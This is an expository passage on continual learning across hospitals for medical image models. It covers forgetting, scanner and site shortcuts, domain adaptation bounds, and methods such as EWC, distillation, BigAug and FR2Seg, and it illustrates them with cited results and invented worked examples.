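The matrix $H_A$ holds the second derivatives of A's loss, which describe how steeply the loss rises in each direction. For example, if a model has two weights and $L_A = 10(w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.1(w_2 - 1)^2$, moving $w_1$ by 0.5 from its best value adds 2.5 to the loss at A, while moving $w_2$ by 0.5 adds only 0.025. Site B's loss contains no information about this difference, so plain fine-tuning changes $w_1$ if that lowers the loss at B, regardless of the effect at A.

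In *Segmentation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions across Hospitals*, Karthik, Kerbrat and colleagues (2022) measured the loss in performance on brain MRI scans of 290 people from eight hospitals. Their network outlines lesions and is scored by Dice. Most of the hospitals used FLAIR scans, in which fluid looks dark, but Milan used only T2-weighted scans, in which fluid looks bright. The table gives each hospital's backward transfer in Dice, averaged over nine runs.

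| Hospital, in training order | People | Scans | Plain fine-tuning | With a replay buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 80 | FLAIR | −0.070 | +0.005 |
| Karolinska, Stockholm | 51 | FLAIR and T2 | −0.171 | +0.037 |
| Milan | 47 | T2 | −0.284 | +0.001 |
| Rennes | 51 | FLAIR | −0.083 | −0.012 |
| NIH | 28 | FLAIR | −0.119 | −0.002 |
| Montpellier | 13 | FLAIR | −0.061 | +0.032 |
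| San Francisco | 12 | FLAIR | −0.061 | −0.008 |
| Marseille (last, so nothing to forget) | 8 | FLAIR | 0 | 0 |

Performance fell most at Milan, probably because every later hospital used a different kind of scan. The order of the sites therefore affects where performance drops. Had Milan come last, no later training could have reduced performance there, but the switch to T2 scans might have damaged performance at the FLAIR hospitals. Karthik and colleagues also trained on the hospitals in nine random orders, and replay beat plain fine-tuning in all nine. They don't give a single figure for how much the order matters.

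The replay buffer was large relative to the dataset. It held up to 20 people per hospital, which is about 120 of the 226 people in the first seven training sets when 80% of each hospital's people are used for training. The experiment therefore shows only that keeping about half the earlier data largely prevents forgetting.

### An example in which nothing is forgotten

Suppose a model must decide whether an image shows a tumour, and half the images at every site do. It can use two cues. The first is a sign of disease in the tissue, which gives the right answer for 80% of images at every site. The second is a mark that one type of scanner leaves on its images. At site A, staff use that scanner mostly for patients with suspected tumours, so predicting a tumour when the mark is present and no tumour when it is absent is right for 95% of images. The same rule is right for 90% of images at site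 B, but for only 10% at the target site, where staff use the scanner mostly for routine screening.

Assume that each cue is equally reliable for both labels, and that for a given label the two cues make their errors independently. The best classifier then adds up log-odds. The log-odds of a tumour are the natural logarithm of the probability of a tumour divided by the probability of no tumour. A cue that is right with probability $p$ adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when it points to a tumour and subtracts the same amount when it points the other way:

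- The true sign contributes $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ at every site.
- The mark contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ at site A.
- The mark contributes $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ at site B.

When the sign points to a tumour but the mark is absent, the total is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55 at site A (a tumour probability of about 17%) and 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81 at site B (about 31%). The best classifier therefore answers "no tumour" at both sites. Its output always matches the mark, because it follows the mark when the cues disagree, and when they agree, both lead to the same answer.

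| Site | Best classifier at A and at B (follows the mark) | Classifier that uses only the true sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 80% |
| Target | 10% | 80% |

This model's accuracy at site A is 95% both before and after training on site B, so it has forgotten nothing and its backward transfer is zero. Its average accuracy at the source sites is 92.5%. Joint training on both sites wouldn't help. If A and B supply equal numbers of images, the mark predicts the correct label for 92.5% of the combined data and the sign for 80%, so the best classifier for the combined data still follows the mark. A replay buffer that kept every image from site A would therefore lead to the same rule and the same 10% accuracy at the target site.

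The best possible rule at the target would read the mark in reverse and score 90%. But nothing in the data from A and B indicates that the mark will reverse, or even become less reliable.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Real images contain such cues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model to identify the source of each X-ray. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of new images from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana.

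One cue to an X-ray's source was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to diagnose disease. To test whether it does, the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The results are in AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random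 patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed on new patients from the same two hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this shortcut also made the model worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

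In the natural data, a combined test set also made the loss at a new site look larger than it was. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together and 0.815 in Indiana, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, because pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

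Sequential training changes which shortcuts a model can learn. While the model trains on Mount Sinai images alone, the hospital's identity can't help it separate sick patients from healthy ones, but cues that vary within the hospital still can. In the same study, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A replay buffer mixes images from several hospitals, so it could make the hospital's identity a useful shortcut again if disease rates differ between them.

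Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every bad cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital where most positive X-rays show treated patients, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Hospital cues in tissue slides

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found similar cues in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. They trained networks to identify the hospital that submitted each slide. Average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain most of the result. Making the slides' colours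 more alike lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that even features from a network never trained on medical images could be used to identify the hospital with 70% accuracy among more than 140 institutions.

Howard and colleagues tested whether models relied on these cues by trying to predict 58 clinical and genetic characteristics from the slides under two kinds of test. In the standard test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and the test data. In the stricter test, each hospital's slides were either all in the training data or all in the test data. The stricter test lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had predicted in the standard test.

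The size of the loss depended on what the model had to predict. For breast cancer patients, the AUC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Ancestry varies greatly between hospitals because they serve different populations, so a model can predict it well by recognising the hospital. The AUC for tumour grade and the main breast cancer subtypes, which pathologists can see in the tissue, fell little or not at all. Some of the genetic changes were rare, so chance may account for part of the drop in AUC for genetic changes.

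The same reasoning suggests that a strong visible sign gives some protection against failure at a new site. In the invented example, if the true sign were right 97% of the time, its log-odds of 3.48 would outweigh the mark's even at site A. Tumour detection in Camelyon17 has a strong visible sign, which may be why models there lose some accuracy at new hospitals but still do much better than guessing.

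### How far accuracy falls in practice

In *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020) trained a network on ChestX-ray14, the public NIH collection, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. The mean AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for collapsed lungs and from 0.88 to 0.76 for enlarged hearts. Different scanners and hospital procedures may explain the drop, but errors in the labels may also explain it.

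A model's score can also drop at a new site because the images there are harder. In *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find lung nodules on CT scans made with one scanner setting, then tested it unchanged on scans from three other sources. They also trained a separate model on each source's own data. They scored the models by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more nodules with fewer false alarms.

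| Source of the CT scans | Model trained on the first source only | Model trained on that source's own data |
|---|---|---|
| GE scanner, low-frequency setting (first source) | 0.645 | 0.653 |
| GE scanner, high-frequency setting | 0.372 | 0.441 |
| Siemens scanner | 0.509 | 0.643 |
| LNDb, a separate collection | 0.136 | 0.454 |

The first model's score dropped by 0.273 on the second GE setting, but a model trained on those scans scored only 0.069 higher. Most of the drop therefore came from harder images or the small amount of training data, not the change of setting. On LNDb the corresponding gap between models was 0.318. LNDb's nodules averaged 6.0 mm across, against 8.3 mm in the collection that supplied the other three sources, so the patients differed as well as the scanners.

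Forgetting can't explain any of these gaps, because the first model had trained on only one source. When Perkonigg and colleagues continued training through all four sources with no protection, average backward transfer was 0.000. In a second task, outlining parts of the heart on MRI scans, it was −0.018 Dice and varied widely between runs. In both tasks, the shift between sources was gradual, which is gentler than an abrupt switch between hospitals.

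### An upper limit on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the error at a target site can be. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ at the source and at the target. For a two-class problem, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

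$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error at the source, which ordinary training reduces.

The second term measures how much the images differ between the sites, in ways that matter to these classifiers. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of the images at the source and some fraction at the target. Half the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers. Calculating it requires images from both sites but no labels. With limited samples, the formula needs a further term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

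The third term, $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve at the two sites. It is large if the sites attach different labels to similar images, because no classifier can be right at both sites about an image they label differently. In the pneumonia study, for example, Mount Sinai's positive labels included cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources' labels were stricter.

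The invented example shows how the terms combine. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain four rules: follow the sign, follow the mark, or do the opposite of either. The source is an equal mix of A and B.

- The source error of the mark rule is 0.075.
- The sign and the mark disagree on 24.5% of source images and 74% of target images, so half the divergence is 0.495.
- The best single rule for both places is the sign, with an error of 0.2 at each, so $\lambda$ is 0.4.

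The limit on the mark rule's target error is 0.075 + 0.495 + 0.4 = 0.97, and its true error is 0.90. The limit for the sign rule is 0.2 + 0.495 + 0.4 = 1.095, which is uninformative, although its true error is 0.2. The formula gives the worse rule the lower limit because only the first term depends on which rule the model uses. Reducing the source error further therefore does not remove the shortcut. If the features left out the mark, $\mathcal{H}$ would contain only rules based on the sign, the divergence would fall to zero, and the limit on the sign rule would be 0.6.

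The limit describes the worst case and predicts actual error poorly. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sites' images apart. When a network separates Mount Sinai images from NIH images almost perfectly, the estimated divergence is near its maximum and the limit on the target error exceeds 100%. Yet the AUC of a pneumonia model trained only on NIH images fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The differences that let a classifier tell two hospitals apart may not affect a model's diagnoses.

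In continual domain generalisation, the developer can't estimate the second or third term during training because the target site has supplied no images or labels.

### Why no method can guarantee accuracy everywhere

A better method can't remove the need for assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which is more than continual domain generalisation allows. They assume that any image occurring at both sites has the same label at both. They prove that the learner still has no guarantee of working well at the target site unless two conditions both hold: the images at the two sites are similar in the sense of the second term, and some single classifier works well at both sites.

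The proof uses two possible target sites that give the learner the same data. The source images are at the odd positions on a line and the target images are at the even positions, very close together. All the source images have the label 0. The target images all have the label 1 at one site and the label 0 at the other. The learner produces the same classifier for both sites, and its two error rates add up to 100%, so at one or both sites it is wrong for at least half the images. Collecting more source data or more unlabelled target images doesn't help.

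In the tumour example, the data from A and B are also equally compatible with a target where the mark is right 10% of the time and one where it is right 95% of the time. Following the sign gives 80% in both cases, but choosing it requires assuming, without support from the data, that tissue looks much the same everywhere while scanner habits vary. For many diseases that assumption is reasonable. The theorem shows only that a method's success depends on some such assumption about what stays the same, not that generalisation fails in practice.

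### Why the variety and order of source sites matter

More source sites can supply evidence for that assumption. Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to several sources by giving each site $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and training one classifier on the weighted mixture $D_\alpha$. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, the trained classifier's error exceeds that of the best classifier for the target by at most

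$$2\gamma_\alpha + d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_\alpha, D_T),$$

where $\gamma_\alpha$ is the smallest total error of any single classifier on the mixture and the target. The divergence is between the target and the mixture, so several sites together can resemble a new hospital even if none of them does alone. Adding a site helps if it brings the mixture closer to the target. More images from hospitals like those already included improve the statistical estimate but leave the divergence where it was.

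Suppose the developer adds site C, where the mark is right 60% of the time. Over A, B and C in equal parts, the mark is right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the sign's 80%, so joint training still produces a model that scores 10% at the target. If the developer also adds site D, where the mark is right half the time, the mark's average over the four sites falls to 73.75%. The best classifier for the combined data now relies on the sign and scores 80% at the target. Adding C and D helped because the mark's reliability varied between sites while the sign's did not. Ten more sites like A would have made the mark look more reliable.

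Sequential training can lose this advantage. If plain fine-tuning runs long enough at each site to reach the best rule there, the final model depends only on the last site. When trained in the order A, B, C, D, the model ends up following the sign and scores 80% at the target. In the reverse order, it ends up following the mark and scores 10%. Preventing forgetting would help in the reverse order, because sites C and D contain the evidence against the shortcut. It would not help a model trained only on A and B, because those sites contain no such evidence.

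A similar pattern may explain one of the worst results in Janetzky and colleagues' experiments. On the forest-cover data, plain fine-tuning scored 8.1% at the unseen wilderness area. Guessing among six equally common classes would give about 16.7%, so the relationships the model had learned were misleading there. The four standard methods that replayed stored samples from the earlier areas did much better at the same target, but still reached only about 38%.

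## Protecting old weights and altering the current site's images

Two kinds of method improve on plain fine-tuning without keeping any images. To limit forgetting, weight protection penalises changes to weights that mattered at earlier sites. Augmentation alters the current site's images during training to add more variety than the site supplies, which is meant to reduce the drop in accuracy at unseen sites.

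### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose training at site A has ended at weights $\theta_A$. At site B, the developer minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2.$$

The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method protects site A as a whole, and $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring on weight $i$. It comes from the Fisher information, calculated on A's data at $\theta_A$:

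$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

If $F_i$ is large, a small change in the weight noticeably changes the probabilities the model gives to labels at A. Near a minimum, $F_i$ approximates the matching diagonal entry of $H_A$, the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss.

In the earlier example with two weights, $L_A = 10(w_1-1)^2 + 0.1(w_2-1)^2$. The second derivatives are 20 and 0.2, so if $F_i$ equals them and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is exactly $L_A$. If site B's loss is $(w_1-2)^2 + (w_2-2)^2$, plain fine-tuning moves both weights to 2 and raises the loss at A from 0 to 10.1. EWC moves $w_1$ only to 1.09 but moves $w_2$ to 1.91, which gives a loss of 0.17 at A and 0.83 at B. A penalty that treated both weights alike and also kept the loss at A to 0.17 would leave a loss of 1.52 at B.

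Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. With a uniform penalty, the network kept much of its performance on the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, while with EWC it learned both.

The approximation uses only the diagonal of $H_A$, so it ignores cases where changing two weights together does more or less damage than the total from changing each alone. It also describes A's loss well only near $\theta_A$, and a very different site B may require moving the weights further.

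EWC stores no images, only the old weights and one $F_i$ for each of them. For a ResNet-18 that takes about 94 MB, slightly less than the buffer of 5,000 Camelyon17 patches. Calculating the Fisher values takes another pass through A's images after training, so the developer has to do it before deleting them. With a third site, the developer can keep a separate penalty for each earlier site or merge them into one. The method is ten years old but still in use. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it with the same diagonal weights.

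### Synaptic intelligence and distillation

Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, avoids the extra pass by measuring importance during training. At every training step, it multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the loss in that direction. Added up over the whole run and with the sign reversed, these products give $\omega_i$, the part of the fall in the loss that weight $i$ accounts for. If the weight moved by $\Delta_i$ in total, its importance is

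$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi},$$

summed over all earlier sites. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty at the next site is $c\sum_i \Omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$, where $c$ plays the part of $\lambda$.

Suppose training at A starts from (0, 0) in the two-weight example. The loss falls by 10.1, of which $w_1$ accounts for 10 and $w_2$ for 0.1, and each weight moves by 1. Without $\xi$, the importances are 10 and 0.1, and with $c = 1$ the penalty again equals $L_A$. In real training, noise in the slopes tends to inflate the importances, so Zenke and colleagues usually choose $c$ below 1. A side effect of the constant $\xi$ is that a weight that barely moved gets little protection even if it matters. This may be a drawback for pretrained networks, because many of their weights start close to a good value.

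Distillation protects the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to change. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), the developer first runs the old model on the new site's images and records its outputs. The new model then trains on the true labels and on the recorded outputs together. In its simplest form, with $q_i$ as the old model's output for image $x_i$, the loss at site B is

$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B}\Big[L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\,L\big(h(x_i),\,q_i\big)\Big].$$

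The original method gave each task its own outputs, so the two terms applied to different parts of the network. When every site has the same classes, both terms apply to the same output and can conflict. Suppose a patch from hospital 2 shows a tumour, but the old model gave a tumour only 30% probability. With cross-entropy and $\lambda = 1$, the loss for that patch is lowest when the new model outputs 65%, halfway between the label's 100% and the old model's 30%.

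The method needs only a copy of the old model and no statistics from site A. But it compares the old and new models only on site B's images. If site A's slides have a much darker stain than site B's, the models can agree on every patch from site B and still differ on patches from site A.

### How protection preserves shortcuts

None of these methods distinguishes a sign of disease from a scanner mark. EWC and synaptic intelligence protect a weight if changing it would raise the loss at an earlier site, so they also protect the weights behind a shortcut that worked there.

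In the invented tumour example, let the model's log-odds of a tumour be $w_s s + w_m m$, where $s$ is +1 if the true sign points to a tumour and −1 if it doesn't, and $m$ is defined the same way for the mark. After training at site A, where the mark is right for 95% of images and the sign for 80%, the best weights are $w_s = 1.39$ and $w_m = 2.94$. Both have the same Fisher value, about 0.043, so EWC protects the weight on the mark, which is a shortcut, as strongly as the weight on the true sign.

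Training then moves to site D, where the mark is right only half the time. Plain fine-tuning reduces $w_m$ to zero, and the model scores 80% at the unseen target site. EWC pulls $w_m$ back towards 2.94. If $\lambda$ is above about 4.5, $w_m$ stays larger than $w_s$, so the model still follows the mark and scores 10% at the target, much worse than without protection.

EWC helps in the reverse order, when the model trains at D and then A. Plain fine-tuning in that order produces a model that relies on the mark, but EWC with $\lambda$ above about 0.7 keeps the model relying mainly on the sign. A $\lambda$ near 1 works in both orders because the penalty roughly replaces the missing site's loss, so training resembles joint training on A and D. If the only sites are A and B, no value of $\lambda$ helps, since the model learns the shortcut even when trained jointly on both.

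Distillation causes the same problem in a different way. The old model's answers on D's images follow the mark, so training the new model to match those answers teaches it to follow the mark too, even though D is the only site whose labels contradict the mark.

Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore important, and Verma and colleagues name sensitivity to such settings as a major drawback of these methods. Without site A's validation images, a developer can't easily tell whether a value is too high or too low.

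### Stacked augmentation

Augmentation discourages the shortcut by altering training images so that unreliable cues no longer predict the label. If the developer could add the scanner mark to random images and remove it from others, the mark would match the label only half the time, and even a model trained only at site A would learn to rely on the sign. But the developer has to know which features vary between sites. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem makes this kind of assumption unavoidable, and here the developer makes it by choosing which image changes to apply.

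In *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for scans that later papers call BigAug. It stacks up to nine transformations on each training image in a fixed order, applying each with probability 0.5 and at a random strength.

| What varies between sites | Transformations | Examples of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Sharpening, blurring, noise | Blur with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 |
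| Appearance | Brightness, contrast, random rescaling of intensity | Contrast exponent (gamma) of 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Shape and position | Rotation, scaling, deformation | Rotation by up to 20°, scaling from 0.4 to 1.6 times |

If the nine draws are independent, an image undergoes four or five changes on average, and one in 512 stays unchanged. The method also applies changes of shape to the expert's outline, so the image and label still match. It stores nothing from any site.

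Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained networks on a single small dataset for each of three tasks: outlining the prostate on MRI, the left atrium of the heart on MRI, and the left ventricle on ultrasound. They then tested on datasets from other sources. Averaged over the tasks, Dice at the unseen sources was 49.8% with random cropping alone and 80.0% with all nine transformations. No single transformation averaged more than 63.6%, and different ones helped in different places:

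| Unseen dataset | Cropping only | With sharpening | With scaling | With all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI-ISBI13, prostate MRI | 58.0 | 82.8 | 60.8 | 85.4 |
| ASC, left atrium MRI | 4.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 65.5 |
| CETUS, second scanner maker, ultrasound | 51.7 | 59.5 | 84.1 | 84.9 |

The main argument for stacking is that a developer can't know in advance which of these rows a new hospital will resemble. The four transformations that did best individually reached 74.9% when combined, 5 points below the full set.

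The gain shrinks when the training data are already varied. A model trained on 465 prostate scans from medical centres around the world averaged 87.5% on four other datasets with cropping alone and 89.6% with BigAug. The large improvement therefore applies mainly to a model trained on one narrow source, as a sequentially trained model is at its first site.

### FR2Seg: storing a site's average appearance

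BigAug uses the same ranges for every site. *FR2Seg* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what each site's images look like and gives later images that appearance. It also adds a weight penalty, so it combines both kinds of method.

The technique rests on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low-frequency waves are broad and smooth, and their amplitudes largely capture overall brightness and shading, which tend to differ between scanners. The phases carry most of the information about where things are. The method then works as follows:

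1. After training on a site, the developer takes the low-frequency amplitudes of each image and averages them over the site. With the paper's settings, this average is a grid of about 23 × 23 numbers, or roughly 2 KB. It becomes the site's stored "style" $S$.
2. At a later site, the method picks a stored style at random for each training batch. It replaces the images' own low-frequency amplitudes with the stored ones, keeps the phases and converts the result back. The new image shows a patient from the current site with the shading of an earlier one, so the expert's outline still applies. The model trains on the original and the altered image with equal weight.
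3. To find the weights to protect, the method also mixes the two appearances partway, for example 30% old style and 70% original. It compares the model's output for the mixed image with the same mixture of its outputs for the two full versions. Weights that strongly affect the difference count as important for consistent output.
4. At later sites, a penalty of the same form as EWC's discourages changes to these weights. (The printed formula for importance can be negative, which would reward change, so the method presumably uses its absolute value.)
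5. Each earlier site's penalty gets its own strength. The saved model from that site outlines the new site's training images, and its Dice score there multiplies its scores from the sites in between. An earlier model with Dice scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have a strength of about 0.5. Penalties from sites whose models transfer poorly therefore count for less.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on prostate MRI from six sites and on retinal photographs from four. All figures are Dice scores in per cent.

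| Method | Prostate, sites A to F | Backward transfer, A to F | Prostate, sites F to A | Retina, sites A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.82 | −25.26 | 58.62 | 76.34 |
| Distillation (*Learning without Forgetting*) | 73.96 | −18.21 | 65.57 | 81.91 |
| EWC | 75.06 | −8.18 | 71.91 | 82.20 |
| FR2Seg | 88.30 | −1.43 | 79.68 | 85.18 |
| Joint training | 90.38 | 0.03 | 88.57 | 89.86 |

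FR2Seg scores 88.30, recovering about nine-tenths of the gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training, but it recovers only about seven-tenths in the reverse order. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the prostate score to 81.61, while removing the altered training images lowered it to 85.45. The two parts overlap, though, because the method also uses altered images to decide which weights to protect.

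The paper claims "excellent generalizability to new sites", but it reports no score at an unseen site. The 88.30 figure is the average of the accuracy table's diagonal and every cell below it, so at each stage of the sequence it covers only sites the model had already trained on. (For the invented three-site table, this average is 89.7, compared with 88 for the finished model.) The cells above the diagonal would have tested the claim without any further training, at least for unfinished models. The experiment provides good evidence about forgetting but almost no direct evidence about performance at a new hospital.

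Besides the small styles, FR2Seg saves the six most recent models by default, which on the prostate data means one from every site. With only the latest model saved, it scored 86.74 on that data, still ahead of the other sequential methods. Saving only the latest model is probably better where privacy matters, because a model saved right after training at hospital 1 has none of the protection that later forgetting may give that hospital's patients. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say that averaging the amplitudes prevents privacy leakage, but they don't test this. The claim is plausible for a site with many patients and less certain for one with a dozen.

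### A comparison at unseen sites

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Synchronous Memorizability and Generalizability with Site-Modulated Diffusion Replay*, trained on sites A to E of the same prostate data, in that order, and did hold back site F as the target. In a second task, outlining three parts of the heart, they trained on scans from Siemens, Philips and GE machines in turn and tested on Canon scans. The paper introduces their own method, which trains on generated images, but its baselines allow a comparison between weight protection and augmentation.

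*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) introduced FISH, one of the baselines, to favour changes to the weights that help at several sites at once. The algorithm copies the model, updates the copy on one batch from each site in random order, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy's. If the sites' gradients point in similar directions, repeating this strengthens cues the sites share.

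The table gives the finished models' Dice scores in per cent.

| Method | Prostate, average of A–E | Prostate, unseen site F | Heart, average of three makers | Heart, unseen Canon | Needs from earlier sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.2 | 84.62 | 82.3 | 75.68 | Current weights |
| EWC | 89.4 | 88.72 | 83.3 | 81.97 | Weights and Fisher values |
| BigAug | 87.2 | 90.17 | 85.9 | 87.59 | Current weights |
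| FISH | 87.4 | 91.88 | 86.7 | 86.29 | Samples from several sites at once |
| Joint training | 92.6 | 92.92 | 88.7 | 89.14 | All images |

Xu, Wang and colleagues don't state what earlier data the baselines could use. FISH matches gradients across sites, so it can't run as designed on the current site alone. Either it had real or generated samples from earlier sites, or the researchers changed it. *Learning towards Synchronous Network Memorizability and Generalizability for Continual Segmentation* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of their paper, kept data from two real patients per site and described methods for generalisation as training on that buffer together with the new site. If the later comparison followed the same practice, FISH scored 91.88 with stored or generated samples, and BigAug may have had some too, though it doesn't need them. EWC's score is more likely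 to be buffer-free, since the method has no use for old images.

If BigAug did use only current images, augmentation beat weight protection by 1.5 points at site F and by 5.6 points on the Canon scans. This is likely because BigAug already widens the range of training images at site A, where EWC has nothing to protect and is identical to plain fine-tuning. The paper's forward transfer, in the version that averages every cell above the diagonal, fits this explanation. It was 65.8 for plain fine-tuning, 67.0 for EWC and 78.2 for BigAug, compared with 78.4 for joint training.

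Protecting old weights also lowered scores at later sites. EWC scored 86.28 at site E, the last in training, where plain fine-tuning reached 93.22. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that restricting updates makes it harder for the model to adapt. But EWC kept a score of 93.33 at site A, where BigAug scored 85.18. A developer could combine the two methods, since BigAug changes the images and EWC changes the loss, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

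The margin at site F is weak evidence on its own. The site has only 12 patients, the scores have no measure of spread, and the tests of other training orders include neither EWC nor BigAug. Site F may also be easy to generalize to. In *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), a model that had not trained on site F scored 86.63 there, against 87.53 for one that had. At site E the corresponding scores were 61.22 and 85.43. (This assumes that both papers letter the sites the same way.) When Zhang, Xue and colleagues reversed the training order and held back site A instead of F, plain fine-tuning's score at the unseen site fell from 82.77 to 67.87. The larger difference on the Canon scans makes it more believable that augmentation helps. Janetzky and colleagues also tested EWC at unseen sites, on Camelyon17 and WM-811K.

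### Shifts that augmentation doesn't imitate

On site E, the hardest in the adversarial-attack comparison, BigAug raised the unseen score only from 61.22 to 63.57. Across all six prostate sites, each held back in turn, the average score was 80.35 with BigAug and 79.80 without it, and at two sites the score was slightly lower with BigAug. BigAug's nine transformations evidently covered little of how the sites differed.

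BigAug can't imitate some shifts. Its gamma adjustment changes contrast but never makes a darker pixel brighter than a lighter one, so no setting can turn the multiple sclerosis study's FLAIR scans, where fluid is dark, into T2 scans, where fluid is bright. BigAug doesn't change colour, so it can't imitate the staining differences in Camelyon17. Brightness and blur don't correspond to anything real on a wafer map. No change to the images can imitate a hospital whose experts draw the outline by a different rule.

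Augmentation can also do harm if it is too strong. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) tested BigAug on outlining a small area of grey matter in MRI scans of the spinal cord. With the default settings, average Dice at unseen centres was 73.5%, slightly below the 74.3% without BigAug. At one centre it fell from 85.6% to 76.8%. The altered images lost quality, and the edges of the outlines became too smooth. After a wide search for better settings, the average rose to 76.5%. If the search used scores from the target centres, a developer with no target data could not repeat it. On photographs of skin lesions, BigAug was not competitive even after a wide search, and the paper suggests that its types of change may not suit the task.

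Sequential training lets a developer check the choice of transformations by testing the current model on each new site before training on it. If accuracy drops sharply at hospital 3, for example, the transformations used at hospitals 1 and 2 probably didn't cover some difference in its images, and the developer can add one that does from hospital 3 onwards.

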